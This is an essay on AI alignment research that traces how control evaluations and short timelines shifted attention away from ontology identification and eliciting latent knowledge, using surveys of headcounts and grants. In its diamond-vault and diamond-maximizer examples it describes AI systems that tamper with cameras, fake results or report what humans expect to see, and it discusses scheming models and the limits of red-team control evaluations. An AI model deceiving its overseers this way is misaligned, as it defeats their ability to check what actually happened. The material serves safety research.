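# How short AI timelines and control evaluations affected alignment research on ontology identification

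## What ontology identification asks, and why control is easier to measure

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their developers intend. An ontology here is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world. People state goals and questions in their own concepts, such as diamonds, robbers or patients, but an AI system that learned its picture of the world from data may use quite different ones. Identifying its ontology means finding what in the system's internal concepts corresponds to a concept people care about, so that the goal or question keeps its meaning.

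Many alignment researchers in the 2010s considered some version of ontology identification central. Since about 2022, the field has grown mostly in other directions, including AI control, the design and testing of safety measures that should hold even if a model is uncooperative. People often attribute this change to forecasts that powerful AI will arrive sooner. Whether it was sound prioritization or a drift towards work with quick, visible results depends partly on what each kind of work can measure.

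### The diamond maximizer and ontological crises

The standard illustration comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work that the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started. The thought experiment involves a program with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. It uses diamond because the amount of diamond has a crisp definition, the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, whereas happiness or justice would bring in disputes about values. The difficulty is writing the goal down so that it picks out real diamonds. The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Or they may know this and still be unable to find the diamonds inside the program's own model of its surroundings.

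Finding the parts of an AI's world model that represent real objects is hard even for AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory inputs and gives the most weight to those that have predicted best. People can interpret the programs' outputs, which are predictions of what a webcam will show, but nobody has a general rule for interpreting anything else in the programs. Even if one of them contained a model of the room in atomic detail, we wouldn't know which part of the code represented carbon. AIXI can therefore maximize only functions of what it senses. If its designers made it maximize pictures of diamonds, it would do best by taking control of the webcam and feeding it those pictures.

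Suppose the programmers instead fix the program's representation to the atomic physics of 1900. The program stores each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of that atom's bonding partners. Its goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects, so anyone can find the diamonds in the model. Then experiments show that atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. The program can't, because all its hypotheses are made of classical atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The program would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer, and we can't predict what it would do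 in the real world as a result.

Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding, which means attaching the old goal to the new picture of the world in the way common sense would. The entry offers no formula for this and lists no known candidates. A practical system would model the world at several levels, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered a new particle, so the problem can arise without new physics. Rebinding can also involve a choice of values. A program that has learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra ones, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to people deciding how far a chimpanzee counts as a person, once they describe persons in terms of brain regions and abilities.

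Peter de Blanc (2011) gave an early formal statement of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Pärnpuu (2016), a philosophy thesis from Tartu titled *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits him with defining it first. De Blanc's agent starts with an ontology O₀ that its programmers understand, and they write a utility function U that gives each state of O₀ a number. The agent then adopts a better ontology, O₁. This causes an ontological crisis, because U has no value for any state of O₁ and the agent can't rank its options. De Blanc proposes a map φ from O₁ back to O₀. To score a new state, the agent finds the old state it corresponds to and uses that state's score, so the new utility function is U∘φ. Because the match is rarely exact, φ gives a probability distribution over old states.

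Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc adds a second map in the other direction and requires the pair to let each ontology stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new ontology. The two ontologies should also agree about what the agent will sense. A search program looks for the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

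De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, its goal is to stand at the right end, and its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best φ from ten runs of the search mapped each end to the matching end and split the middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other position, which is surely what the programmers wanted. But this example is easy because the sensors single out the right end under both ontologies, so agreement about sensory predictions is enough to determine where the goal goes. It would not be enough if the goal concerned a diamond and the sensor were a camera that can't distinguish the diamond from a good fake. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc, and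 it requires too much computation for large ontologies.

Later formal work frames the problem the same way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a function λ that turns a course of events x into a list of feature values. A linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ that recovers one system's features, λ(x), from another's, λ′(x), so that Ψ(λ′(x)) = λ(x) for every x. A correct translation can therefore be defined exactly, but finding one for a trained neural network is harder because nobody can read λ′ directly off the network.

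### Eliciting latent knowledge

Ten years after de Blanc's paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved the question from hand-built agents to trained networks, whose concepts nobody designed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when humans cannot check the answer. This problem is known as ELK.

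In their example, an AI system runs a vault with a diamond in it. A predictor takes in the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure goes through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. People judge only the video because most of the interesting sequences are too complicated for them to follow. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond, and people can't tell from the video which has happened.

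Yet the predictor could hardly predict the picture from a doctored camera unless its internal computation represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They train it on human answers, and to keep those answers reliable they use only scenes that people fully understand, such as ones in which a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering is crude. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully in scenes that people can't judge.

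Two different reporters fit this training. The direct translator looks up the predictor's own variables and converts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault. The human simulator computes what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, without using the predictor's other information about the diamond.

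Here z stands for the predictor's internal variables, v for the video and actions, t for the translation into human terms, and h for human inference. The direct translator outputs t(z) and the human simulator outputs h(v). The training labels are also h(v), because they came from people looking at videos and actions. In every training scene people were right about what happened, so t(z) = h(v) and both reporters get a perfect score. They give different answers only in the last row of this table, and the training set has no scene like it.

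| Scene | In the training set? | Human answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a flawless fake image | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

If people do make mistakes in labelling, matters get worse, because the simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the translator.

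Much of the report looks for something that would break the tie, using a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case where it fails. The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues, and then supply the labels. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate an unusually careful colleague who thinks of every trick the operator could have used. Another proposal is for AI assistants to teach people until their understanding catches up with the predictor's. This may never be practical, since training a network on data can take far fewer resources than acquiring knowledge by doing science. In the most radical proposal, people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. This runs into the same problem as the diamond maximizer, because the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and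 people who use it could then label only the observations themselves.

Penalizing complicated reporters favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator, when the predictor is large enough. A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. A translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which grows with the predictor and can eventually become more complicated than the human model.

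Christiano and colleagues reserve the term "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK, in which the predictor reasons in an orderly, probabilistic way with its own variables and the key challenge is to work out how these correspond to human ones. They were unsure whether this made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty. ARC was less guarded when it announced the report, describing the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

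*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof of the tie between the two reporters. It models training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that record which variables affect which others and what information the agent has when it decides. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. The main result is that if an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, a training method that is indifferent among agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is a simulator.

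The "may" in the main result leaves open how often real training would produce the simulator. The premise that training is indifferent between the two reporters also need not hold for a method that inspects the agent's internals instead of relying on its answers alone. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, so it shows that shared concepts do not guarantee honest answers. Friedl and colleagues make this assumption to set ontology mismatch aside, and they concede that without it even defining ELK may be difficult, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

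Researchers still use the pair of reporters to frame new work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) starts from this pair and trains a language model under many levels of oversight. The hope is that in deployment the model will answer as it would to an ideal evaluator, but Friedl and colleagues' result implies that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee this.

ELK is part of what might be called "abstraction-centred research", which studies how concepts form, when two systems share them and how to translate between them. This research also includes work on natural abstractions, which starts from the idea that the world favours certain concepts, so very different learners converge on them. Natural latents are an attempt to specify those concepts mathematically. Parts of agent theory, including de Blanc's paper, also belong here because they study how an agent's goals attach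 to its model of the world.

### Control evaluations

AI control is the use of safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to defeat them. Its practitioners don't need to know what the model's concepts are or whether its goals are good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends control once models are capable of causing harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) expresses the claim that developers would have to defend as the probability of an unacceptable outcome, given that the AI system schemes, meaning that it deliberately deceives its overseers in pursuit of its own goals. This probability is defined without reference to how the model represents the world. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, two risk reports from the developer Anthropic, including the one on its model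 Claude Opus 4.6, already rely heavily on claims of this type.

A control evaluation estimates how well safeguards would hold against an uncooperative model. Its designers decide which outcomes are unacceptable, and a red team playing the part of the model attacks the safeguards to try to cause one. Because the test measures what a model could do if it tried, the result can be a number, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* bases much of its optimism on the argument that evaluating control requires only evaluating capabilities, which it considers comparatively tractable. *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how tractable this is. It doubts that anyone who understands a model's capabilities poorly could be 99.9% sure, rather than 70% sure, that a red team has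 caught everything.

### What each kind of work can measure

A team that changes a safeguard can rerun the control evaluation and compare the two numbers. Even a bad number is useful, because the developer then knows to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the deployment. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, were looking for either a training method for which nobody can find a counterexample or a counterexample that defeats every method anyone can think of. Either would be a large advance. Until researchers find one, their work produces a growing list of refuted proposals, which clarifies the problem but doesn't measure how safe a particular model is.

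Ontology identification and control differ less than they seem to in feedback time, the wait before a researcher learns whether an approach works. Christiano and colleagues knew that many machine-learning researchers thought alignment theory had poor feedback loops, and they shared much of the concern. But they argued that the builder–breaker game also provides feedback, since a researcher can try out many training methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one. This is true when the game refutes a method. When a method survives, the players have only failed to think of a counterexample, and in 2021 the available models were too weak for some of the experiments that would confirm that the method works. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and Christiano gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the whole picture; ARC later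 changed course. So research can give quick feedback on ideas and still have a long payoff horizon, the time from starting a line of research to its first use in making a system safer. In control, feedback time and payoff horizon are closer, because the red team attacks safeguards that a developer could deploy.

ELK and control evaluations differ most in cases where people cannot see the truth. ELK is meant for those cases. If people could tell whether the reporter was right about the hidden theft, they would not need it, and as long as they can't, a perfect score on everything they can check is no evidence that the reporter is the translator rather than the simulator. Control evaluations largely avoid this difficulty because the designers construct the situation and know what the red team attempted and whether it worked. ELK researchers can use the same approach by building models with hidden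 knowledge that the experimenters already have, and Friedl and colleagues list such models among the experiments they would like to see. But it is an assumption that results about planted knowledge carry over to things no human knows.

Control evaluations have the same blind spot, however. They use a red team to stand in for the model, and they underestimate the risk if the model could find strategies that no red team would think of or cause damage that the designers would fail to recognize. Control is easier to measure while people can still judge what happened and match the model's ingenuity, but this advantage shrinks as models surpass people's ability to do either.

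How much weight to give this depends on timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI systems of a stated capability will exist. If little time is left, a method that yields usable estimates now is appealing. Christiano and colleagues also worried about running out of time, but took this as a reason to do the theory early. They feared that a safety method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, too fast for anyone to develop another, and that there might be little time between experiments becoming straightforward and solutions becoming urgent. They also acknowledged that optimists they had spoken to often hoped instead that people could get by with weaker systems whose work they can still understand, and let those systems help solve alignment.

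## Counts of researchers, papers and grants

Four informal surveys, one for each year from 2022 to 2025, estimate how many people worked on each approach to alignment. They can help show whether ontology identification lost researchers or only grew more slowly than the work around it. The surveys show no clear fall in headcount for the main theoretical programmes. They give somewhat better support for a fall in those programmes' share of alignment researchers, though the groups are so small that one or two people can change the result.

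### The baseline in 2022

Thomas and Eli (2022) spent about 75 hours working out who was doing what for *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They estimated that work based on natural abstractions took up the equivalent of about two people working full time (2 FTE). Thomas, who wrote most of the survey, was well placed to know because he was then in a training programme under John Wentworth, the main researcher on natural abstractions. ARC had three researchers, who worked on both ELK and tests of whether language models could seek power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on goals and agency, had 11 research staff.

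Redwood Research had 12 to 15 research staff working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Redwood later led the work on AI control, which had no separate entry at the time.

The entries that give staff numbers add up to roughly 230 to 250 people working in alignment. This total includes researchers, other staff and students but leaves out most academics, so it is only a rough measure of the field's size. Natural abstractions and ARC together made up about 2% of it, or about 7% with all of MIRI's research staff, several of whom worked on other questions. Ontology identification was therefore already a very small part of the field by headcount before control appeared in any of these surveys. Control could not have grown mainly by drawing people away from ontology identification,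 because so few worked on it, and control's first researchers came from Redwood, which had been working on other problems.

Short timelines were already a reason to doubt theoretical research at this point. Thomas gave one of MIRI's projects, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time. He based this on a median forecast of about ten years and said he would be much more optimistic with more time.

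### The yearly reviews

Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) began an annual series. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* continued it. The unit in all three is the research agenda, a loose set of papers and people with similar methods or aims. The reviewers used only public information and spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

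The table combines their estimates with the 2022 baseline. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, and to translate between an AI system's ontology and ours. ARC's row covers ELK at first and "heuristic explanations" later, formal explanations of a network's behaviour that should predict when an unusual input will produce an extreme output. Capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, are a separate agenda from control evaluations, although control evaluations depend on them.

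| Agenda | FTE 2022 | FTE 2023 | FTE 2024 | FTE 2025 | Listed outputs 2024 | Listed outputs 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | about 2 | "2?" | 1–10 | 1–10 | 3 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | within MIRI's 11 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| ARC: ELK, later heuristic explanations | 3, including evaluations | no figure | 1–10 | 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| Control | no entry | "10?" | 9 | 5–50 | 5 | 22 |
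| Capability evaluations | within ARC's 3 and elsewhere | 13 at ARC, about 50 elsewhere | 100+ | 100+ | about 27 | 34 |

ARC is the only organisation in the table where evaluations visibly outgrew ELK. In 2022 it had a staff of three, and its evaluation work was a project of Beth Barnes. A year later Gavin counted 13 people working on evaluations there and could list no public output from the ELK side, which was trying to develop a framework for heuristic arguments.

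### How far the ranges reach

Arb Research's "Ontology Identification" category contained natural abstractions (1 to 10 FTE) and the learning-theoretic agenda (3 FTE) in 2025, for a total of 4 to 13 FTE. Control had between 5 and 50 FTE. Control could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 times (5/13) to 12.5 times (50/4) the size of the category, so these figures alone don't establish that control is larger.

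The midpoints of the ranges favour control, with about 16 people to about 6 in ontology identification. These midpoints are geometric means (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), a common choice for ranges that span a factor of ten. But the reviewers chose wide ranges because they did not know where the true numbers lay within them, and taking a midpoint does not reduce that uncertainty.

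The category also covered different work in different years. In 2023 and 2024 it included natural abstractions and ARC's work. In 2025 Arb Research moved ARC's work to "Theory" and added the learning-theoretic agenda, so the 2025 count covers a different group of people from the earlier counts. The combined estimate for all three agendas, which avoids this problem, is 5 to 23 FTE in both 2024 and 2025. The estimate for control went from 9 FTE in 2024 to 5 to 50 in 2025, so control could have shrunk by almost half or grown more than fivefold.

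Estimates of the number of people working on routine post-training (adjusting a trained model's outputs with human feedback and similar methods) went from about 1,000 in 2023 to "1000+" in 2024 and ">500" in 2025. The last two are lower bounds, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but it is more likely that the reviewers changed their guess than that AI companies halved this work in a year. If a guess about the largest group in the field can change by a factor of two, a difference of three or four people between small agendas means very little.

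The totals are also uncertain because Arb Research lists some people under more than one agenda. Adding up the researchers under each agenda would count these people more than once. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell are listed under both natural abstractions and corrigibility, which aims at AI systems that accept correction. Sam Eisenstat is listed under both natural abstractions and agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency.

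Only the gap for capability evaluations is too large for these problems to explain. More than 100 people worked on them in 2025, up from an estimate of about 63 in 2023. The 2025 figure is over four times the highest possible figure for the three theoretical agendas combined. By then evaluations were a large enough field that Arb Research gave them a top-level section with twelve agendas, including tests for deception and for whether a model deliberately underperforms. The surveys therefore show that evaluation in general became much larger than theoretical work on ontology identification, but they don't show whether control evaluations did.

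### Headcount and share

Neither agenda appears to have lost researchers in large numbers. The learning-theoretic agenda grew from two full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2023 to three in 2024 and stayed there. The estimate for natural abstractions went from about two FTE to a range that includes two. The reviewers named one person under natural abstractions in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025, though some may work on it only part-time.

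MIRI is the exception. It had turned to policy by 2024, for reasons specific to its history, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* moved its agent foundations programme to a list of inactive agendas. The review added that some members continued to work on alignment elsewhere. One was probably Abram Demski, who was doing this research at MIRI in 2022 and whom Arb Research lists in 2025 under agent foundations, an entry with ten outputs and no staff estimate. It is unclear how many researchers the subject lost when MIRI closed its programme.

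Arb Research puts the growth of the whole field at around 20% a year, or a factor of 1.2² = 1.44 from 2023 to 2025. The learning-theoretic agenda grew by a factor of 1.5, so on these figures it kept its share of the field, although its growth consisted of one person. Natural abstractions would have needed 2 × 1.2³, or about 3.5 FTE, in 2025 to keep its 2022 share. If it still had 2 FTE, its share fell by about 42%. The range of 1–10 FTE is consistent with both 2 and 3.5.

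The lists of outputs are more informative. The three theoretical agendas had 13 listed outputs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, an increase of about 60%. Control's more than quadrupled, from 5 to 22. The reviews contained about 300 links in total in 2024 and 800 in 2025, so the theoretical agendas' share fell from about 4% to under 3%. Arb Research attributes part of the rise in links to having searched harder. This affects the shares, but it affects the comparison between theory and control only if the extra searching favoured one of them.

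The count for control may be inflated. Seven of its 22 items have "safety case" in their titles, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and only two of those seven explicitly mention control. Another item is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a funding programme. The natural abstractions list is also padded. It includes a theory called condensation twice, once in its author's paper and once in a post about it, and one entry is only a researcher's name. Even without the safety cases, control has 15 items, three times its total for 2024. Its relative growth is therefore probably real, but the size of that growth depends on which items are counted.

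A reader of the 2025 review also found that three outputs listed for another agenda had correct links but invented titles, and that a critique listed there did not exist. He suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and he did not know how many other sections had similar errors. These errors show that nobody checked every item, but they have little effect on the counts of outputs because the links still lead to real work.

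The method has two biases, with opposite effects on the comparison between early theory and control work. Arb Research concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on, and in 2024 the reviewers left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. They would therefore miss early theory, which can spend years as private notes before anyone publishes a definition. But because they relied on public information, they would also miss unpublished control work inside AI companies. The lists and staff estimates don't show which omission is larger.

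The spread of control across organisations is better evidence than any of the FTE figures, because it is easier to find out whether a company has a team working on control than to guess how many hours its members spend on it. In 2023 and 2024, the people named under control were from Redwood. In 2025, Arb Research named Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also listed a control team at Anthropic and a team at Google DeepMind that covers control and alignment evaluations. None of the safety teams it lists at the large AI companies has natural abstractions as its subject.

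*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says in its editorial that the turn towards control instead of alignment, which the reviewers had noticed the year before, "seems to have continued". They estimated 9 FTE for control, against Gavin's "10?" in 2023, so headcount can't have been their reason for saying so. They may have meant control in a broader sense. Both reviews had a main category called "Control the thing", which included post-training and edits to a model's internals along with Redwood's work. A turn towards control in this sense means more work on shaping or containing what models do, and it could happen without anyone new running a control evaluation.

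### Whether interpretability counts

All these comparisons count only the theoretical agendas as ontology identification. Gavin noted in 2023 that much of interpretability was "incidentally aiming at" the same thing, and the 2024 reviewers repeated the point. They also listed ontology identification among the ways interpretability might help alignment. Interpretability had a much larger staff, with about 80 FTE in 2023 for the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks and 100+ in 2024 for a broader entry.

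Two interpretability agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review closely fit the definition of ontology identification. Researchers on the first (an estimated 50 to 100 FTE) look for directions in a model's internal state that correspond to concepts such as deception or planning. Researchers on the second (10 to 50 FTE) study the geometry of representations and whether some simple structure underlies the beliefs of all well-trained models. Arb Research cross-references the second agenda to natural abstractions. If these agendas count, ontology identification is at least as large as control, for which the highest estimate is 50 FTE.

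There is a good reason to keep them apart, at least for the first agenda. A researcher who looks for "deception" inside a model usually starts with a human concept and labelled examples, then searches for something in the model that tracks the labels. This doesn't show what happens where people can't label correctly, which is the case ELK was meant for. Arb Research describes the main use of the work as cheap monitoring that flags some hidden misalignment in deployed systems. Such a monitor can be useful even if we don't know whether the model's concept matches ours everywhere.

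The evidence for a shift in share is therefore strongest for theoretical research that seeks general conditions under which concepts match. Empirical work on the concepts inside particular models did well over the same period. Whether ontology identification was neglected depends on how much of the problem one thinks this empirical work can address.

There was still demand for a solution. Gavin observed in 2023 that one ambitious plan did not need ELK but did "require that we solve ontology". Under this plan, AI systems would help build a detailed model of the world that people understand, and an AI system's actions would then be verified against it. The plan became part of a wider agenda, guaranteed-safe AI. Gavin's successors estimated that 10–50 FTE worked on this agenda in 2024 and 10–100 in 2025, and they repeated the observation both times. At the midpoints of those ranges, more people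 worked on this agenda, which needs a solution, than on the theories that might supply one.

### Grants

For money, the fullest figures are in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, which collected publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024.

| Agenda | Announced funding, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | more than $10 million |
| Control | $6,398,000 |
| ARC's theoretical work | $1.7 million |
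| Learning-theoretic agenda | $123,000 |
| Natural abstractions | no figure |
| Capability evaluations | no figure; perhaps tens of millions |

Control received about 3.5 times as much funding as ARC's theory work and the learning-theoretic agenda combined. The difference in staff that year was less clear, with an estimated 9 people working on control and between 4 and 13 on the other two.

The control figure probably includes money for other work. In 2023 Gavin put Redwood's total resources at $5.3 million and listed that sum under both control evaluations and a separate project on detecting tampered measurements. The theoretical figures are probably too low. If the learning-theoretic agenda had two people in 2023 and three in 2024, $123,000 comes to about $25,000 per person-year, which would hardly support a full-time researcher. Some of the money evidently came from other sources. The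 2024 reviewers mention that Kosoy had support from ARIA, a British government research agency, through its funding for guaranteed-safe AI.

These sums are also weak evidence of how much a funder values each kind of research, because the costs differ. A theorist needs a salary, while a team that runs experiments on language models also needs engineers and computing power, so the budgets would differ even if the same number of people worked on each.

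Arb Research stopped collecting funding amounts in 2025 but still named funders. That year Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for $40 million in technical safety grants across 21 research areas. This is more than six times the announced funding for control over the previous two years. The division of the money between theory and control would depend on who applied and who received awards.

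Public money went to both control and theoretical research. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the five organisations now listed under control, also funds a theoretical agenda of 5 to 10 people on asymptotic guarantees. They try to prove that a safety process would work given enough data, training time and network capacity. In 2025 the institute and Coefficient Giving were also listed as funders of the learning-theoretic agenda, though neither had been listed the year before. The agenda's staff estimate stayed at three. It is hard to know why without the size of the grants, but the reason was not that large funders refused to support this kind of theory.

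## Why research programmes changed course, and when forecasts moved

The best evidence of why research programmes changed course is what organisations wrote about their own decisions, since counts of researchers and grants don't show reasons. ARC, MIRI, Redwood Research and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind all left dated statements, and John Wentworth, who kept working on abstraction throughout, is a useful fifth case. Reasons people gave at the time are more reliable than those they gave later, because someone who has moved on can easily remember the old work as more hopeless than it seemed. If shorter timelines caused these changes, they should appear among the reasons given at the time, and forecasts should have shortened before the changes.

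### ARC, from ELK to explanations

ARC first changed course by taking a new approach to ELK, which remained its goal. In late 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described the approach using the earlier example of a diamond in a vault. In every training scene, the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it predicts such steady and consistent pictures. When the predictor expects to see a diamond in a new scene, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays steady for a different reason, and the method should flag it. This approach doesn't require finding the predictor's own variable for "diamond".

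The plan needed a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. ARC had spent much of 2022 looking for one, and by the end of the year the search took up about a third of its research. Another third went into using explanations to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was how to find explanations in trained networks, and ARC thought there was a good chance this was impossible.

ARC's stated reasons were about the merits of the approach. It might solve ELK, and it might also catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit later. Researchers could also test it in experiments with clear answers, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) and checking whether a detector could identify when the trigger was responsible. ARC added that interpretability research would benefit from "downstream" tasks like this one because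 they would show whether researchers were making progress. Google DeepMind's team reached the same conclusion a little over two years later.

Beth Barnes's evaluations project at ARC, now called METR, was "largely siloed from ARC's other work", according to an early METR description. Paul Christiano, who then led ARC, was one of the project's advisers. The project began to separate from ARC in 2023, when it announced that it would become an independent nonprofit. The growth in ARC's evaluation staff therefore probably came from hiring for a new project rather than moving theorists off ELK.

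ARC's theory team stayed small, and ARC paused hiring for it in January 2024. That October, ARC described most of the approaches in the original ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". Its new methods had produced mixed results by then. In one experiment, researchers estimated how often small language models would produce certain rare outputs. The method based on heuristic explanations did better than sampling outputs, but it did not beat red-teaming (searching directly for inputs that cause them).

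ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes another change of goal, to predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Its author preferred this goal because it was more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications, and he credited it with most of the fastest progress he had seen at ARC since 2022. A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in a comment under the critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC had much clearer answers to most of its questions in 2026 than in 2025. Both are insiders' opinions, but they agree about when progress sped up.

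The part of the plan closest to ELK did not make the same progress. In a 2026 account from ARC, a researcher writing for himself lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". He says that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it. ARC thus moved away from ELK in steps, giving technical reasons for each. In an undated statement, ARC said it would continue with such theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about their tractability or grew enough to branch out, and neither condition depends on when powerful AI arrives.

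In the summer of 2026 Christiano returned to lead ARC and its theoretical research. In his announcement, he gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If those methods failed, he expected that efforts to delay dangerous systems would probably gain months or years, and that people would spend much of that time on emergencies, so he wanted some of the thinking done in advance. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimated that its work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

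Christiano also expected that if ARC's approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is quick for theoretical work. He acknowledged a strong argument against the project. Existing methods may be good enough in principle but fail because developers apply them badly, in which case more work on applying them would help more than a new theory.

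### MIRI, from research to policy

MIRI's history most clearly supports an explanation based on timelines, but MIRI's disappointment with its own research began earlier. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. His judgement was about lack of progress and not specifically about agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

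In 2023, MIRI decided to put policy and communications first, and it explained why in January 2024 (MIRI, 2024). It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. An international agreement to halt AI development also looked less remote, because policymakers and the public had responded better than expected to warnings about AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise cited growing pessimism about solving alignment "in time" and relatively more hope for agreements between governments.

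Judging whether research will finish "in time" requires both a forecast of when AI will arrive and an estimate of how much research remains. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of 9 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52. MIRI wrote that its timelines had already been short before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out, and that these language models made only some of its staff more pessimistic. Thomas's forecast in 2022 had been about ten years. A forecast of nine or ten years is a reason to leave theory only for someone who thinks theory will take longer.

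MIRI's second reason for choosing policy was that warnings about AI were getting more public attention. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had drawn many readers, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. If the public had ignored these warnings, MIRI would have had less reason to choose policy, however short its timelines were.

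Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for empirical work and more research that could support safety standards.

A reader objected to MIRI's pessimism. He estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. He compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. On this view, MIRI's lack of success is weak evidence that theory can't succeed within ten years. This is a fair objection to MIRI's conclusion about the whole field, but MIRI could still reasonably conclude that its own staff would achieve more in policy.

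### Redwood's new work and Wentworth's old work

In late 2022 Redwood Research was still working on a problem close to ARC's. It had developed causal scrubbing, a way to test a claim about how a network produces some behaviour. Researchers replace internal values that should make no difference if the claim is right, then check whether the behaviour stays the same. ARC thought causal scrubbing might supply the definition of "explanation" that its plan needed.

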